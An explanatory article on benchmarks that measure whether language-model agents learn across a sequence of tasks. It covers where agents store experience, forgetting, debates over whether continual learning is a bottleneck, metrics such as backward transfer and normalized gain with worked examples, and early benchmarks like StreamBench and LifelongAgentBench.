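# Lifelong learning benchmarks for language-model agents

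## What does it mean for a language-model agent to keep learning?

Lifelong learning benchmarks for language-model agents give an AI system a sequence of tasks and let it keep notes, procedures or other traces of what it did. They measure whether the earlier tasks help it do later ones better, and whether it can still do the earlier ones afterwards. Researchers have studied lifelong learning, also called continual or incremental learning, for decades in neural networks trained on one task after another, but have only recently applied it to agents. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) presented *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* as the first survey to bring lifelong learning and language-model agents together.

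A language-model agent completes a task in steps, using tools such as a shell, a database or a browser. When asked to fix a bug, for example, it can open the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again, whereas a plain language model only returns text. An agent consists of a backbone, which is the language model itself, and a harness, which is the software around it. The harness assembles the text the model works from at each step (its context), runs the model's tool calls, and stores useful information. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for coding. The same backbone can perform better or worse depending on its harness.

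### Why an agent starts from nothing

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights stay frozen once a developer releases the model, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them. Products that appear to remember their users write text to a separate database and look it up later.

Something like learning does happen within a session. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes trying to write essays with language models. He found the suggestions for the first few paragraphs bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model the result. He complained that this improvement was lost when the session ended. The next session begins with the same weights and an empty context.

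Developers have decent reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. If every piece of user feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably erode its original training. Developers also run their safety evaluations before release, on the assumption that the model people use will be the one that was tested. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* makes this last point at length.

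Ordinary agent benchmarks start the agent fresh on each problem. GAIA, a widely used test of general assistants, presents and scores each problem separately. If files or notes carried over from one problem to the next, each score would depend on what came before, and two laboratories that ran the problems in different orders could not compare results. But such a benchmark cannot detect learning, because it discards the experience an agent would learn from. WildClawBench, a test of automation assistants, does keep its environment running through long workflows, but *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper on professional work, points out that this continuity does not establish that the agent becomes more capable.

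### The update formula

*Continual Learning Exam* gives a compact definition that covers nearly everything researchers mean by the term:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the persistent state, which is everything the agent keeps outside its weights from one task to the next, such as logs, notes, memories and skills. Experience, e, includes tool calls and their results, along with any feedback or reward. The update procedure U takes the old weights, the old state and the new experience and produces new weights and a new state. The index n counts updates, so a single task may contain several, and one update may draw on many interactions.

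For an agent with frozen weights the formula shrinks:

(θ, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θ, sₙ, eₙ)

Only the stored state s changes, so any difference between the agent on its first task and on its hundredth is in s. Copying s to a fresh instance of the same agent transfers everything learned, and deleting s returns the agent to its starting point. The weights still appear on the right-hand side because the backbone model often selects what to store, and a stronger model may learn more from the same experience.

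Agents differ in how much control the backbone model has over their learning. In the simplest systems, fixed rules determine what the agent stores, when it stores it and how it retrieves it. At the next level, the agent itself chooses what to keep, and checks and revises what it has learned. *Continual Learning Exam* places current products such as Codex and Claude Cowork mostly at the first level, with signs of the second.

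One of the benchmark's tasks will be the running example. A chip team depends on an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core whose design is written as source code. Ibex's developers have since fixed some bugs. The agent returns to this codebase for five assignments: it lists the fixes that matter to the team's chip, measures the error in a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old code, gets a security architect to approve the patched core, and writes a notice of known defects for chips that customers have already bought.

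In such a task, the patches that the agent commits to the repository belong to the environment, because they would still be there if a different agent took over. A summary the harness saved to explain those patches belongs to the persistent state s. An agent can therefore benefit from its past work without having learned anything, if that work improved the code.

### Four places to keep experience

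The simplest place to keep what an agent learns is its context. When the agent moves on from listing the fixes to testing the counter, the harness leaves the whole transcript in the model's input, including every command, file and simulator error, so nobody has to guess in advance what will matter. This relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, which researchers demonstrated on a large scale in 2020. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 as something like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term".

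However, a long engineering job can exceed even the one to two million tokens (pieces of words) that fit in several models' contexts, so harnesses condense older material into a summary. The agent then loses whatever the summary omits. Patel describes Claude Code reversing an optimisation that the two of them had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it. An agent on the Ibex project could make the same mistake if its summary recorded that it had patched a file but not why the patch was so awkward.

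Notes and retrieved memories are smaller and more selective. The harness keeps text outside the context and inserts what looks relevant when a new task starts. For Ibex, a useful note would be that one of the upstream fixes needs a signal the old core does not have. The agent finds this out while listing the fixes and needs it again when it adapts them. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that such memories are functionally the same as the summaries that harnesses write when a context fills up, and the two are closely similar. But notes add a selection step, which can bring in irrelevant material. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that Claude's memory system routinely leads the model to mention an irrelevant fact about the user at the end of an answer. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, by contrast, reports that Kimi K2.5 does this and Claude resists it. Both accounts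 are users' impressions.

A skill is a stored, reusable procedure, written as instructions or code, that the agent can load for a later task. For example, the agent might record in a note that the counter misreads, and save as a skill the script that builds the simulator, runs every counter test before and after a patch, and checks the output against two reference models of the instruction set. It could reuse that script when it adapts the fixes and when it prepares the defect notice. By then it has to run the tests on an even older core, where a script with the first core's file paths written into it would fail, so a good skill has to be general enough to work beyond the task it was written for. Some systems use case-based reasoning, which falls between notes and skills. They store whole past cases, retrieve the closest one and adapt its solution.

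The last place an agent can store what it learns is the weights. A developer could train the backbone further on transcripts of the Ibex work, after which the model would tend to write the right kind of patch without notes in its context. Low-rank adaptation takes less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains small extra layers on top, which Transformer compares to sticking notes with your own changes into a cookbook. It suits modest adjustments better than learning a whole new kind of work. Training also makes mistakes harder to repair, because a false lesson is spread over millions of weights and can't be deleted like a sentence in a notes file. Agents in use seldom learn this way. Pathways AI, writing in the second half of 2026, called today's continual learning "entirely explicit", meaning that it consists of text files that a harness puts into the context at the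 right moment.

### Forgetting, and the trade-off behind it

Part of the reason is catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference. Research in 1989 showed that when a neural network learned tasks one after another, each new round of training could overwrite the results of earlier rounds. This happens because all the tasks share the same weights, and training changes those weights to reduce the error on the current data without protecting what the network learned before. A model trained only on Ibex's hardware code for long enough could get worse at writing Python. Researchers proposed several defences in 2016 and 2017, including mixing old examples with new ones, penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and adding new parts to the network. Transformer reports that the problem is no less inevitable in modern language models, and that some evidence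 suggests larger ones forget more. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagrees. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with continual backprop, a modified training algorithm that he and his colleagues developed.

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by losing plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. Protecting the old weights reduces forgetting, but too much protection stops the system from learning. Zheng and colleagues treat this tension, the stability-plasticity dilemma, as the central obstacle to lifelong learning. Freezing the backbone makes θ completely stable, but the dilemma remains for s. A context has a limited size, so new notes compete with old ones for space, and a harness that never discards anything will eventually give the model advice about code that no longer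 exists.

### Is the missing ability a bottleneck?

Much of the recent interest in these questions goes back to Patel's June 2025 essay, which called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results five out of ten. A human editor at that level would improve with feedback, but the models did not. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. He wrote that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that an AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

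Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, took a similar view that November in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He pictured a superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old sent off to learn programming or medicine. He agrees with Patel only in part, because he thinks the most fundamental flaw is that models generalise far worse than people do, which better note-keeping presumably wouldn't fix.

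Amodei has argued since the summer of 2025 that continual learning is not a bottleneck. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he asked listeners to imagine ten million Nobel laureates who could not absorb anything new, and said they would still make many breakthroughs in biology. He added that continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems", one more obstacle that scale and a slightly different way of thinking would overcome. By February 2026 he expected broad training and in-context learning to provide most of what was needed without it, and saw a good chance that a model able to learn on the job would arrive within a year or two. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further, predicting in a quote published by Transformer that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026.

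Others doubt that the weights need to change at all. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that large contexts, good retrieval and stronger models might be enough for any practical purpose, just as engineers built aeroplanes without learning to flap wings. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

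Patel and Amodei disagreed most sharply about code. Amodei observed that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because a codebase is a written memory that few other jobs have. Amodei replied that if reading the codebase gives the model what a new employee needs six months to learn, then having it in context replaces that learning. He seems to be right about a task like Ibex, since the source, its history and the specifications are all on file. A video editor's sense of what an audience enjoys is a harder case. Amodei thinks an agent could reconstruct it from past episodes, viewers' comments and the history of earlier edits, once models are good enough at using a computer. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a job's knowledge is or could be recorded, and how well a model can use it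 in context.

Positions have changed since then. In a December 2025 essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he thought human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 and still holds that models are less productive because they lack these learning abilities, so believing in the bottleneck no longer means expecting slow progress. Douglas's forecast looks doubtful if "solved" requires more than text files, given how Pathways AI described the situation after mid-2026.

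Nearly all the evidence on either side is personal experience. Patel draws on his use of his own production tools, and Amodei on his experience with engineers at Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. A controlled comparison would run one agent through the same tasks twice, once with its persistent state kept and once with that state wiped before every task.

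## How do you measure learning apart from ability?

Running the same agent with and without its persistent state gives a single difference in score. Researchers who train neural networks on a sequence of tasks keep a more detailed record, from which agent benchmarks took most of their terms. They group tasks into families, such as questions about one database or bugs in one codebase. After the learner finishes each family, they test it on all of them, including those it has not reached. R(i, j) is the score on family j after experience through family i.

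A hypothetical agent works through families A, B and C in that order. With no experience, it scores 0.40 out of 1 on each.

| | Test on A | Test on B | Test on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After C | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The diagonal cells (0.70, 0.75 and 0.80) are scores on a family the agent has just finished. The cells below the diagonal are its later scores on the same families, and the cells above are its scores on families it has not started.

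Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, turned such a table into three numbers. Most earlier papers had reported only average performance across tasks. With T families, and b(j) for the score on family j before any experience, their definitions are:

final average = 1/T × Σ R(T, j), for j = 1 to T

backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

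forward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], for j = 2 to T

The final average is the mean of the bottom row, (0.55 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.683. Backward transfer is the average change from the diagonal to the bottom row. The agent fell from 0.70 to 0.55 on A and from 0.75 to 0.70 on B, so its backward transfer is (−0.15 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.10. C is left out because no family came after it. A large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer is the average difference between the agent's score on a family just before starting it and the no-experience score. The agent scored 0.50 on B after A, and 0.50 on C after B, so its forward transfer is (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = +0.10.

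Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried these measures on image classifiers that learned 20 tasks in a row. In one experiment, each task was to classify handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A set of small networks, one per task, reached a final average accuracy of 0.56 and forgot nothing. A single network with a penalty on changing important weights reached 0.55, with a backward transfer of −0.19. Although the averages are nearly the same, the single network had learned much more and then lost it.

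Backward transfer is just as easy to misread on its own, because an agent that learns nothing also shows no forgetting. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* when they tested Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites an agent's own prompt, files and control code. Meta-Harness looked stable on two task streams only because a validation check rejected at least half of its updates. It became much less stable when they removed the check.

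In the original work, b was the accuracy of a network with random weights, which is roughly the accuracy of guessing. An agent with an empty state already has everything its backbone learned in training, so b is high and differs from one agent to the next. Testing agents also takes far more compute. Chen and colleagues saved a copy of the harness after every 50 training tasks and tested each frozen copy on separate tasks from every group. They froze the copies because an agent that kept taking notes during a test would learn from the test. Their longest stream has four groups of 50 test tasks. With five copies of the harness and eight attempts per task, evaluating one method takes 8,000 attempts.

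### One name, several formulas

Papers define forward transfer differently. *Gradient Episodic Memory* measures a head start, the agent's score on a family before it has practised that family. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) takes the agent's score just after learning a task and subtracts the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. Suppose a fresh agent trained only on B would reach 0.80 on B, and one trained only on C would reach 0.80 on C. The invented agent reached 0.75 on B and 0.80 on C, so its forward transfer under the second definition is (−0.05 + 0) / 2 = −0.025, whereas it was positive under the first. Both results are correct, because the agent had a head start on B but ended up slightly worse at it than the agent trained only on B.

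*Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) averages every cell above the diagonal without subtracting a baseline. That gives (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.467 here, though an agent that had learned nothing would get 0.40. The paper reports forward transfer close to 0.1 on a ten-digit problem, which is what guessing would achieve, so a score of 0.1 means no transfer. Under Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure, the same score would mean a head start of ten percentage points.

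A design that takes less compute tests a single task repeatedly. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) picks one task as a probe and tests the agent on it with no prior experience. The agent then does five tasks expected to help with the probe and is tested on it again. After that, it works through 100 other tasks and meets the probe every six to twelve tasks. It stores nothing from the probe. Forward transfer is the average of the later probe scores minus the initial score. Backward transfer averages only the rises above the second probe score, and forgetting averages only the falls below it. Since the agent never learns from the probe, forgetting here means losing the help that related tasks had given.

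The formula for backward transfer also varies. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li et al., 2026) divides each change by the starting score. For the invented agent, this gives −0.15/0.70 and −0.05/0.75, an average of about −14 percent, where the original formula gave −0.10. Changes from low starting scores count for more under this method, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 becomes −50 percent, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 becomes only about −6 percent.

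### Gain

Filling in the full table takes many runs and requires tasks that sort neatly into families. Comparing stateful and stateless runs takes only two passes through the same stream, and the tasks don't have to fall into families. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) is built around this comparison. Its six task streams cover bug fixing, radio monitoring, disease studies, database questions, poker and sales forecasting.

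A simple model explains why the subtraction works. Say that the agent's stateful score on task t is

stateful(t) = a − d(t) + l(t)

where a is the agent's general ability, d(t) is the difficulty of the task and l(t) is whatever earlier experience added. The stateless score of the same agent on the same task is a − d(t). Subtracting removes ability and difficulty together and leaves l(t), which is the gain on that task. A strong model that never learns has a gain of zero, however high its scores are.

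The two runs must differ only in the agent's state. In the bug-fixing stream, each bug therefore comes in a fresh container with the code as it was before the developers fixed it, so earlier patches don't carry over in either run. In the sales stream, the agent's scripts and fitted models carry over from year to year and count as state.

Raw gains aren't comparable between tasks that pay in different units, or between agents that start at different levels. Asawa and colleagues divide by the room the agent had left:

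normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

with each term averaged over the stream. They point to a precedent in education research, a 1998 survey of mechanics test scores from six thousand physics students.

On a task with a maximum score of 1, one agent improves from 0.40 without experience to 0.60 with it, a normalized gain of 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. A second agent improves from 0.65 to 0.70, a normalized gain of 0.05/0.35 = 0.14. The second agent scores higher but learned less. Someone choosing an agent for a job would still pick the second, so Asawa and colleagues also report a normalized reward, which replaces the agent's own stateless score with that of one fixed reference agent running GPT-5.4. The fixed reference keeps old results unchanged when new systems join the ranking.

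The formula assumes that closing a given fraction of the gap to the maximum is equally hard from any starting point, which is doubtful. Going from 0.65 to 0.70 could take more learning than going from 0.40 to 0.60 if the tasks an agent solves last are the hard ones. Choosing the maximum also takes judgement. In the bug-fixing stream it is 1.0, which an agent reaches only by solving every bug in a single step. If the highest realistic score were 0.80, the first agent's gain would be 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

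Normalized gain distorts losses more than gains, because a loss can be larger than the remaining room for improvement. An agent that drops from 0.95 to 0.85 because of bad notes has a normalized gain of −0.10/0.05 = −2, while one that drops from 0.40 to 0.30 has −0.10/0.60 = −0.17. In an average, a single loss from a near-perfect baseline could cancel the gains from several other tasks. Continual Learning Bench avoids this mainly by choosing tasks on which agents start well below the maximum.

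### "Stability" in Continual Learning Bench

Gain doesn't reveal whether an agent adapts quickly to new conditions or carries old knowledge into them. Asawa and colleagues split it in two for this purpose. Each stream consists of variants, stretches in which the environment keeps the same properties. The database stream has 40 questions and switches variant after question 20, when a migration changes tables and columns. Stability is the gain on the first task of each variant, when the agent has only its older experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on all the other tasks, where it has already had some feedback from the current variant. In symbols:

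stability = f × (stateful − stateless on first tasks) / (maximum − stateless)

plasticity = (1 − f) × (stateful − stateless on the other tasks) / (maximum − stateless)

Here f is the fraction of tasks that open a variant, and the denominator is the same as before, so the two parts add up to the normalized gain.

The weight f makes stability and plasticity hard to compare. In the database stream, only questions 1 and 21 open a variant, so f is 0.05. Suppose an agent has a stateless score of 0.40 throughout, gains 0.30 on question 21 and gains 0.20 on each of the 38 questions inside the variants. It gains nothing on question 1 because it has no experience yet. Its stability is 0.05 × 0.15/0.60 = 0.013, and its plasticity is 0.95 × 0.20/0.60 = 0.317. The agent gained most on question 21, at the switch between variants, but the split makes nearly all its learning appear to happen inside them.

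Some of the published values don't seem to fit the formula. Asawa and colleagues report a stability of 13.5 percent for one agent on the radio stream, which has three stages of 30 scans. With f at 1/30 and their reported stateless scores, the formula gives at most about 4 percent. They may have left out the weight.

A bigger problem is that readers would expect a "stable" agent to still be good at its old tasks, but this measure doesn't retest them. Question 21 tests whether knowledge of the old database helps with the new one, and no later question covers the old one. The agent could delete every note on the old layout straight after question 21 without changing its stability score. The score measures a kind of forward transfer at the moment of a switch, not retention.

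Poker is a partial exception because two opponents return later in the stream, at hands 51 and 96. But the formula averages those hands with the first hands against new opponents, and two hands are far too few to show whether an agent still remembers how to beat someone.

Chen and colleagues use "plasticity" and "stability" for other quantities. Their plasticity is the average rise from a family's starting score to its score at the end of its own training. For the invented agent, it is (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.35. Their stability does involve re-testing old families. It is minus the sum of forgetting (the fall from the end of a family's training to the end of the stream) and interference (any fall below the starting score on a family the agent has not begun). The invented agent shows no interference, and its forgetting is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.067, so its stability is −0.067. Backward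 transfer on the same table was −0.10 because it divides the same total by two families instead of three.

*Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) defines stability differently, as the share of tasks solved by a memory-free baseline that the learning agent can also solve. Even a second run of the baseline would probably score below 100 percent, because agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a proposal for coding agents, merges stability and plasticity into one composite score, so an agent with weak stability and one with weak plasticity could get the same result.

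### Uneven difficulty and the order of tasks

A learning curve can rise over the stream because the agent is learning or because the later tasks are easier. Gain corrects for task difficulty by comparing two runs on the same tasks, and backward transfer does so by comparing scores within the same task family. The final average doesn't correct for it, nor does forward transfer without a baseline subtracted.

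The correction assumes that scores follow the simple model above, but they don't at the top and bottom of the scale. In the bug-fixing stream, an agent earns more reward for solving a bug in fewer steps and nothing for an unsolved bug. An agent might learn the whole layout of a codebase and still fail a hard bug in both runs, so its gain on that bug would be zero. Learning also can't raise the score on a task that the stateless agent already solves in one step.

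Order is harder to deal with, because it changes what the agent has learned by the time it reaches each task. Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two different orders. Clin, an agent that stores causal rules, ranked first on average performance in one order and last in the other. On forward transfer it went from first to third. With only four agents and three runs per order, some of these changes in rank could be noise. Qiu and colleagues also found that stream order affects results, in tests with ten environments and three backbones.

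A benchmark can reduce the effect of task order by averaging over different orders. Asawa and colleagues reshuffle the tasks within each variant for their five stateful runs, except where the task fixes the sequence. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses a stronger design in which every agent faces the same 27 random orders of a code-repair stream, so any luck in the order affects all of them, including a control agent that never updates its memory. Storing skills separately for each task family beat a single shared memory by 0.063 on average but beat the control by only 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no learning at all. Without the control, the 0.063 could have been mistaken for the benefit of having a memory.

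Averaging over random task orders hides the effect of particular histories. An agent might do well after helpful tasks and badly after misleading ones, and the results would average out to a mediocre score. PATH-Bench therefore builds sequences in which 70 percent of the tasks come from a set expected to help with the probe, or from a set expected to harm it. To sort the tasks, Yang and colleagues showed each one to three language models as a worked example and checked whether it raised or lowered their scores on the probe. A worked example is only a stand-in for what a memory system would extract from a task, but a block of supposedly helpful tasks did raise the probe scores of all eight agents they tested.

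The boundaries between tasks also affect the scores. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) examines how dividing the same stream differently can make evaluation unstable. For the invented agent, merging A and B into one family gives a score on that family of 0.675 after B and 0.625 after C. Backward transfer is then −0.05, half of what it was, though the agent did the same work.

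### Weak baselines and noisy ones

A system can have a high gain because it started from a low score. In the disease stream of Continual Learning Bench, an agent studies a series of patient datasets and predicts survival for 36 groups of patients. Its score is positive if it beats a naive forecast that gives every group the dataset's average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the twelve systems, +0.795, but also the lowest total score, −0.784. Its stateless total must have been about −1.58, so it improved but still did worse than the naive forecast.

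That baseline is odd because the same model had a stateless total of about +0.58 in the full-context system, which keeps the whole history in its input. With the state wiped, neither system has any history to use, so the gap of more than two points must come from the prompts and tools around the model or from chance.

Luck could be a large part of it, because Asawa and colleagues ran the stateless baseline only once for each system and task. They argue that resampling is unnecessary because stateless tasks don't depend on order, but the model's own randomness can still make it solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Their margins of error for individual tasks are the same for gain as for reward, so they treat the baseline as if it were known exactly.

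In poker, three systems running GPT-5.4 had different stateless winnings, even though they faced the same cards and opponents' rules. Subtracting gain from reward gives stateless winnings of about 134 big blinds for the full-context agent, 90 for one using the Mem0 memory system and 81 for one with a notepad. The full-context agent won the most of the three with its state kept, but it had the worst gain, −38, because its baseline was the highest. A second stateless run could easily have changed the ranking.

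Any measure that subtracts one score from another is vulnerable to noise. If each average for the agent that improved from 0.65 to 0.70 has a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of the difference is √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042. Dividing by the remaining room of 0.35 gives 0.12, nearly as large as the normalized gain of 0.14, so we couldn't tell whether the agent had learned anything. In the bug-fixing stream, the full-context agent with GPT-5.4 has a gain of 0.69 with a standard error of 1.96, which doesn't include the noise in the baseline.

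More attempts help, but they don't remove the problem. Chen and colleagues tested the starting harness in several streams, and it scored 52.5, 50.8 and 50.7 percent on the same group of questions about a Formula 1 database. The harness hadn't learned anything yet, so the spread of nearly two points is presumably noise. Several of the differences in stability between their methods are no bigger than that.

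Measures that cut off at zero make noise look like a real change. Suppose an agent's true probe score stays the same, but the measured score is 0.10 too high half the time and 0.10 too low the other half. PATH-Bench would record 0.05 for both backward transfer and forgetting. Chen and colleagues' stability measure has the same bias, because chance falls count against an agent and chance rises don't make up for them. Subtracting PATH-Bench's forgetting from its backward transfer cancels the noise on average. For the retrieval agent HippoRAG-v2, the published backward transfer of 10.31 points and forgetting of 5.32 points give a net rise of about 5 points.

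### Cost in tokens and money

None of the formulas so far accounts for the number of tokens an agent uses. An agent in the bug-fixing stream scores higher for solving a bug in fewer steps, but steps differ in how much text the model has to read. Suppose a fresh agent takes ten steps and reads 20,000 tokens at each, for a total of 200,000. An agent that carries its whole history might need only six steps but read 150,000 tokens at each, for a total of 900,000. The second agent has a clear positive gain but uses four and a half times as many tokens.

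With GPT-5.4, ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, had the highest total reward in the bug-fixing stream, but it cost $15.70 per run, against $3.60 for the same model with its plain history. Asawa and colleagues list such costs next to gain without combining them, which seems sensible because the value of a saved step depends on who is paying.

Scoring agents on token use can make caching look like learning. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that modify themselves, includes token consumption in its assessment. Claude Code and Codex did best on this measure, a result the paper attributes to caching in the companies' own deployments. Caching lets a provider reuse earlier processing of the same text, so an agent can benefit from it without having learned anything. A stateless run on the same infrastructure would separate the effects of caching from those of learning.

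## How did the first benchmarks test learning over a sequence of tasks?

Four benchmarks from June 2024 to August 2025 tested whether language-model agents improved over a sequence of tasks. They differ most in what connects one task to the next. In the oldest, the tasks share only a type, such as questions about databases. The later ones connect tasks through shared commands, facts and appointments that the agent needs again weeks later, or a common codebase.

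### Learning from correct answers

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) built *StreamBench* by turning seven existing datasets into streams totalling 9,702 items. Three require writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The other four cover Python programming, calls to online tools, medical diagnosis, and questions whose answers depend on several documents. Wu and colleagues shuffled each dataset, so neighbouring items share only their type.

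In StreamBench, the agent answers each item once and is then told only whether it was right. Wu and colleagues chose this feedback because it is easy to collect. A user who won't write out the correct database query may still click a thumbs-up button. An agent's score is its average over the whole stream, including the early items, when it has little experience. The agent never returns to an old item, so StreamBench can measure whether it improves but not whether it retains what it learned.

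The simplest learning method, GrowPrompt, puts the latest items into the prompt along with the agent's answers and a note on whether each was right. MemPrompt keeps every past item and retrieves those that resemble the current one. Self-StreamICL retrieves in the same way but stores only the items the agent answered correctly (ICL stands for in-context learning). MAM-StreamICL extends this to three models, which take turns answering and share one store of correct answers.

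Wu and colleagues compared these methods with a model given only its instructions and with one also given a fixed set of worked examples, prepared in advance. The scores below are percentages, averaged over GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. In the last column, the three models worked together.

| Dataset | Instructions only | Fixed examples | MemPrompt | Self-StreamICL | MAM-StreamICL |
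|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (SQL) | 67.9 | 68.6 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 75.7 |
| CoSQL (SQL) | 50.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| BIRD (SQL) | 29.6 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 35.3 | 36.4 |
| DS-1000 (Python) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 43.1 |
| ToolBench (tools) | 61.4 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 71.3 | 75.9 |
| DDXPlus (diagnosis) | 52.9 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 83.5 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 48.5 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 55.2 |

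Discarding wrong answers helped a lot. On diagnosis, MemPrompt kept them and gained about one point, while Self-StreamICL discarded them and gained nearly 18. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving GrowPrompt and MemPrompt only wrong answers, labelled as wrong. Performance fell, sometimes below that of the model without memory. With only correct answers, both methods beat that model. This is probably partly because feedback on a wrong answer gives little information, since ruling out one of 49 possible diagnoses still leaves 48.

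The fixed examples help separate learning from the benefit of having seen a good answer. On HotpotQA they account for 4.6 of the 6.3 points that Self-StreamICL gains. When Wu and colleagues later ran GPT-4o on the same questions, it scored 66.9 with fixed examples and 67.0 with its own accumulated ones, so accumulating examples added almost nothing. On diagnosis, GPT-4o scored 83.5 with fixed examples and 92.0 with its own. The diagnosis stream has 1,764 patients, about 36 for each disease, so the store will probably soon include an earlier patient with the same illness. This learning is useful but simple, close to looking up a precedent.

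The shared store also did best on diagnosis, where the three models together scored 83.5 and the strongest of them, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 76.0 alone. The models had different weaknesses. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was good at recognising acute rhinosinusitis but struggled with the chronic form, which Haiku could identify. Because only one model answers each item, sharing costs no more than running an average single agent. The gain from sharing was 4.5 points on tool use and under two points on each of the other five datasets.

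### Replaying whole episodes

StreamBench's items need only one answer each, so they hardly test an agent's ability to work through a task in steps. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses multi-step tasks in three environments. It has 500 database tasks, 500 Linux command-line tasks, and 396 questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts that the agent explores one lookup at a time.

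Every task has a list of the skills it needs. The database environment has 22 skills, such as sorting by several columns or nesting one query inside another, and the Linux environment has 29, each a shell command. Zheng and colleagues calculate the share of each task's skills that the other also needs, and use the harmonic mean of the two shares to measure how closely the tasks are related. If one query needs four skills, another needs six, and they have three in common, the shares are 0.75 and 0.50, and the relatedness is 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.60. Each SQL skill appears in at least 20 of the 500 database tasks, so an agent that has practised a skill will meet it again.

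The agent gets a single success or failure at the end of each task. An automatic check compares its answer, or the final state of the database, with the correct one. The database tables and the Linux container are new for every task.

The learning method is experience replay, named after the practice of mixing old examples into a neural network's training data. Here the harness leaves the weights unchanged and copies the agent's most recent successful trajectories, the full records of its commands and their results, into the context before the next task. Self-StreamICL also keeps only successes, but it picks the ones most similar to the new task.

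The table shows the share of database tasks that different backbones solved, depending on how many trajectories the harness replayed. A dash means the run used up the computer's memory.

| Backbone | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – |
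| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | – |

The small Llama model quadrupled its score, but probably more by learning how to format and submit answers than by learning SQL. After four examples it was only as good as the similarly sized Qwen model with none, and the next 60 examples added just 0.05. Zheng and colleagues list answers in the wrong format and answers that the agent never submitted among the common failures, and one or two worked examples would fix both. The Qwen models, which could already do the tasks, gained little or got worse.

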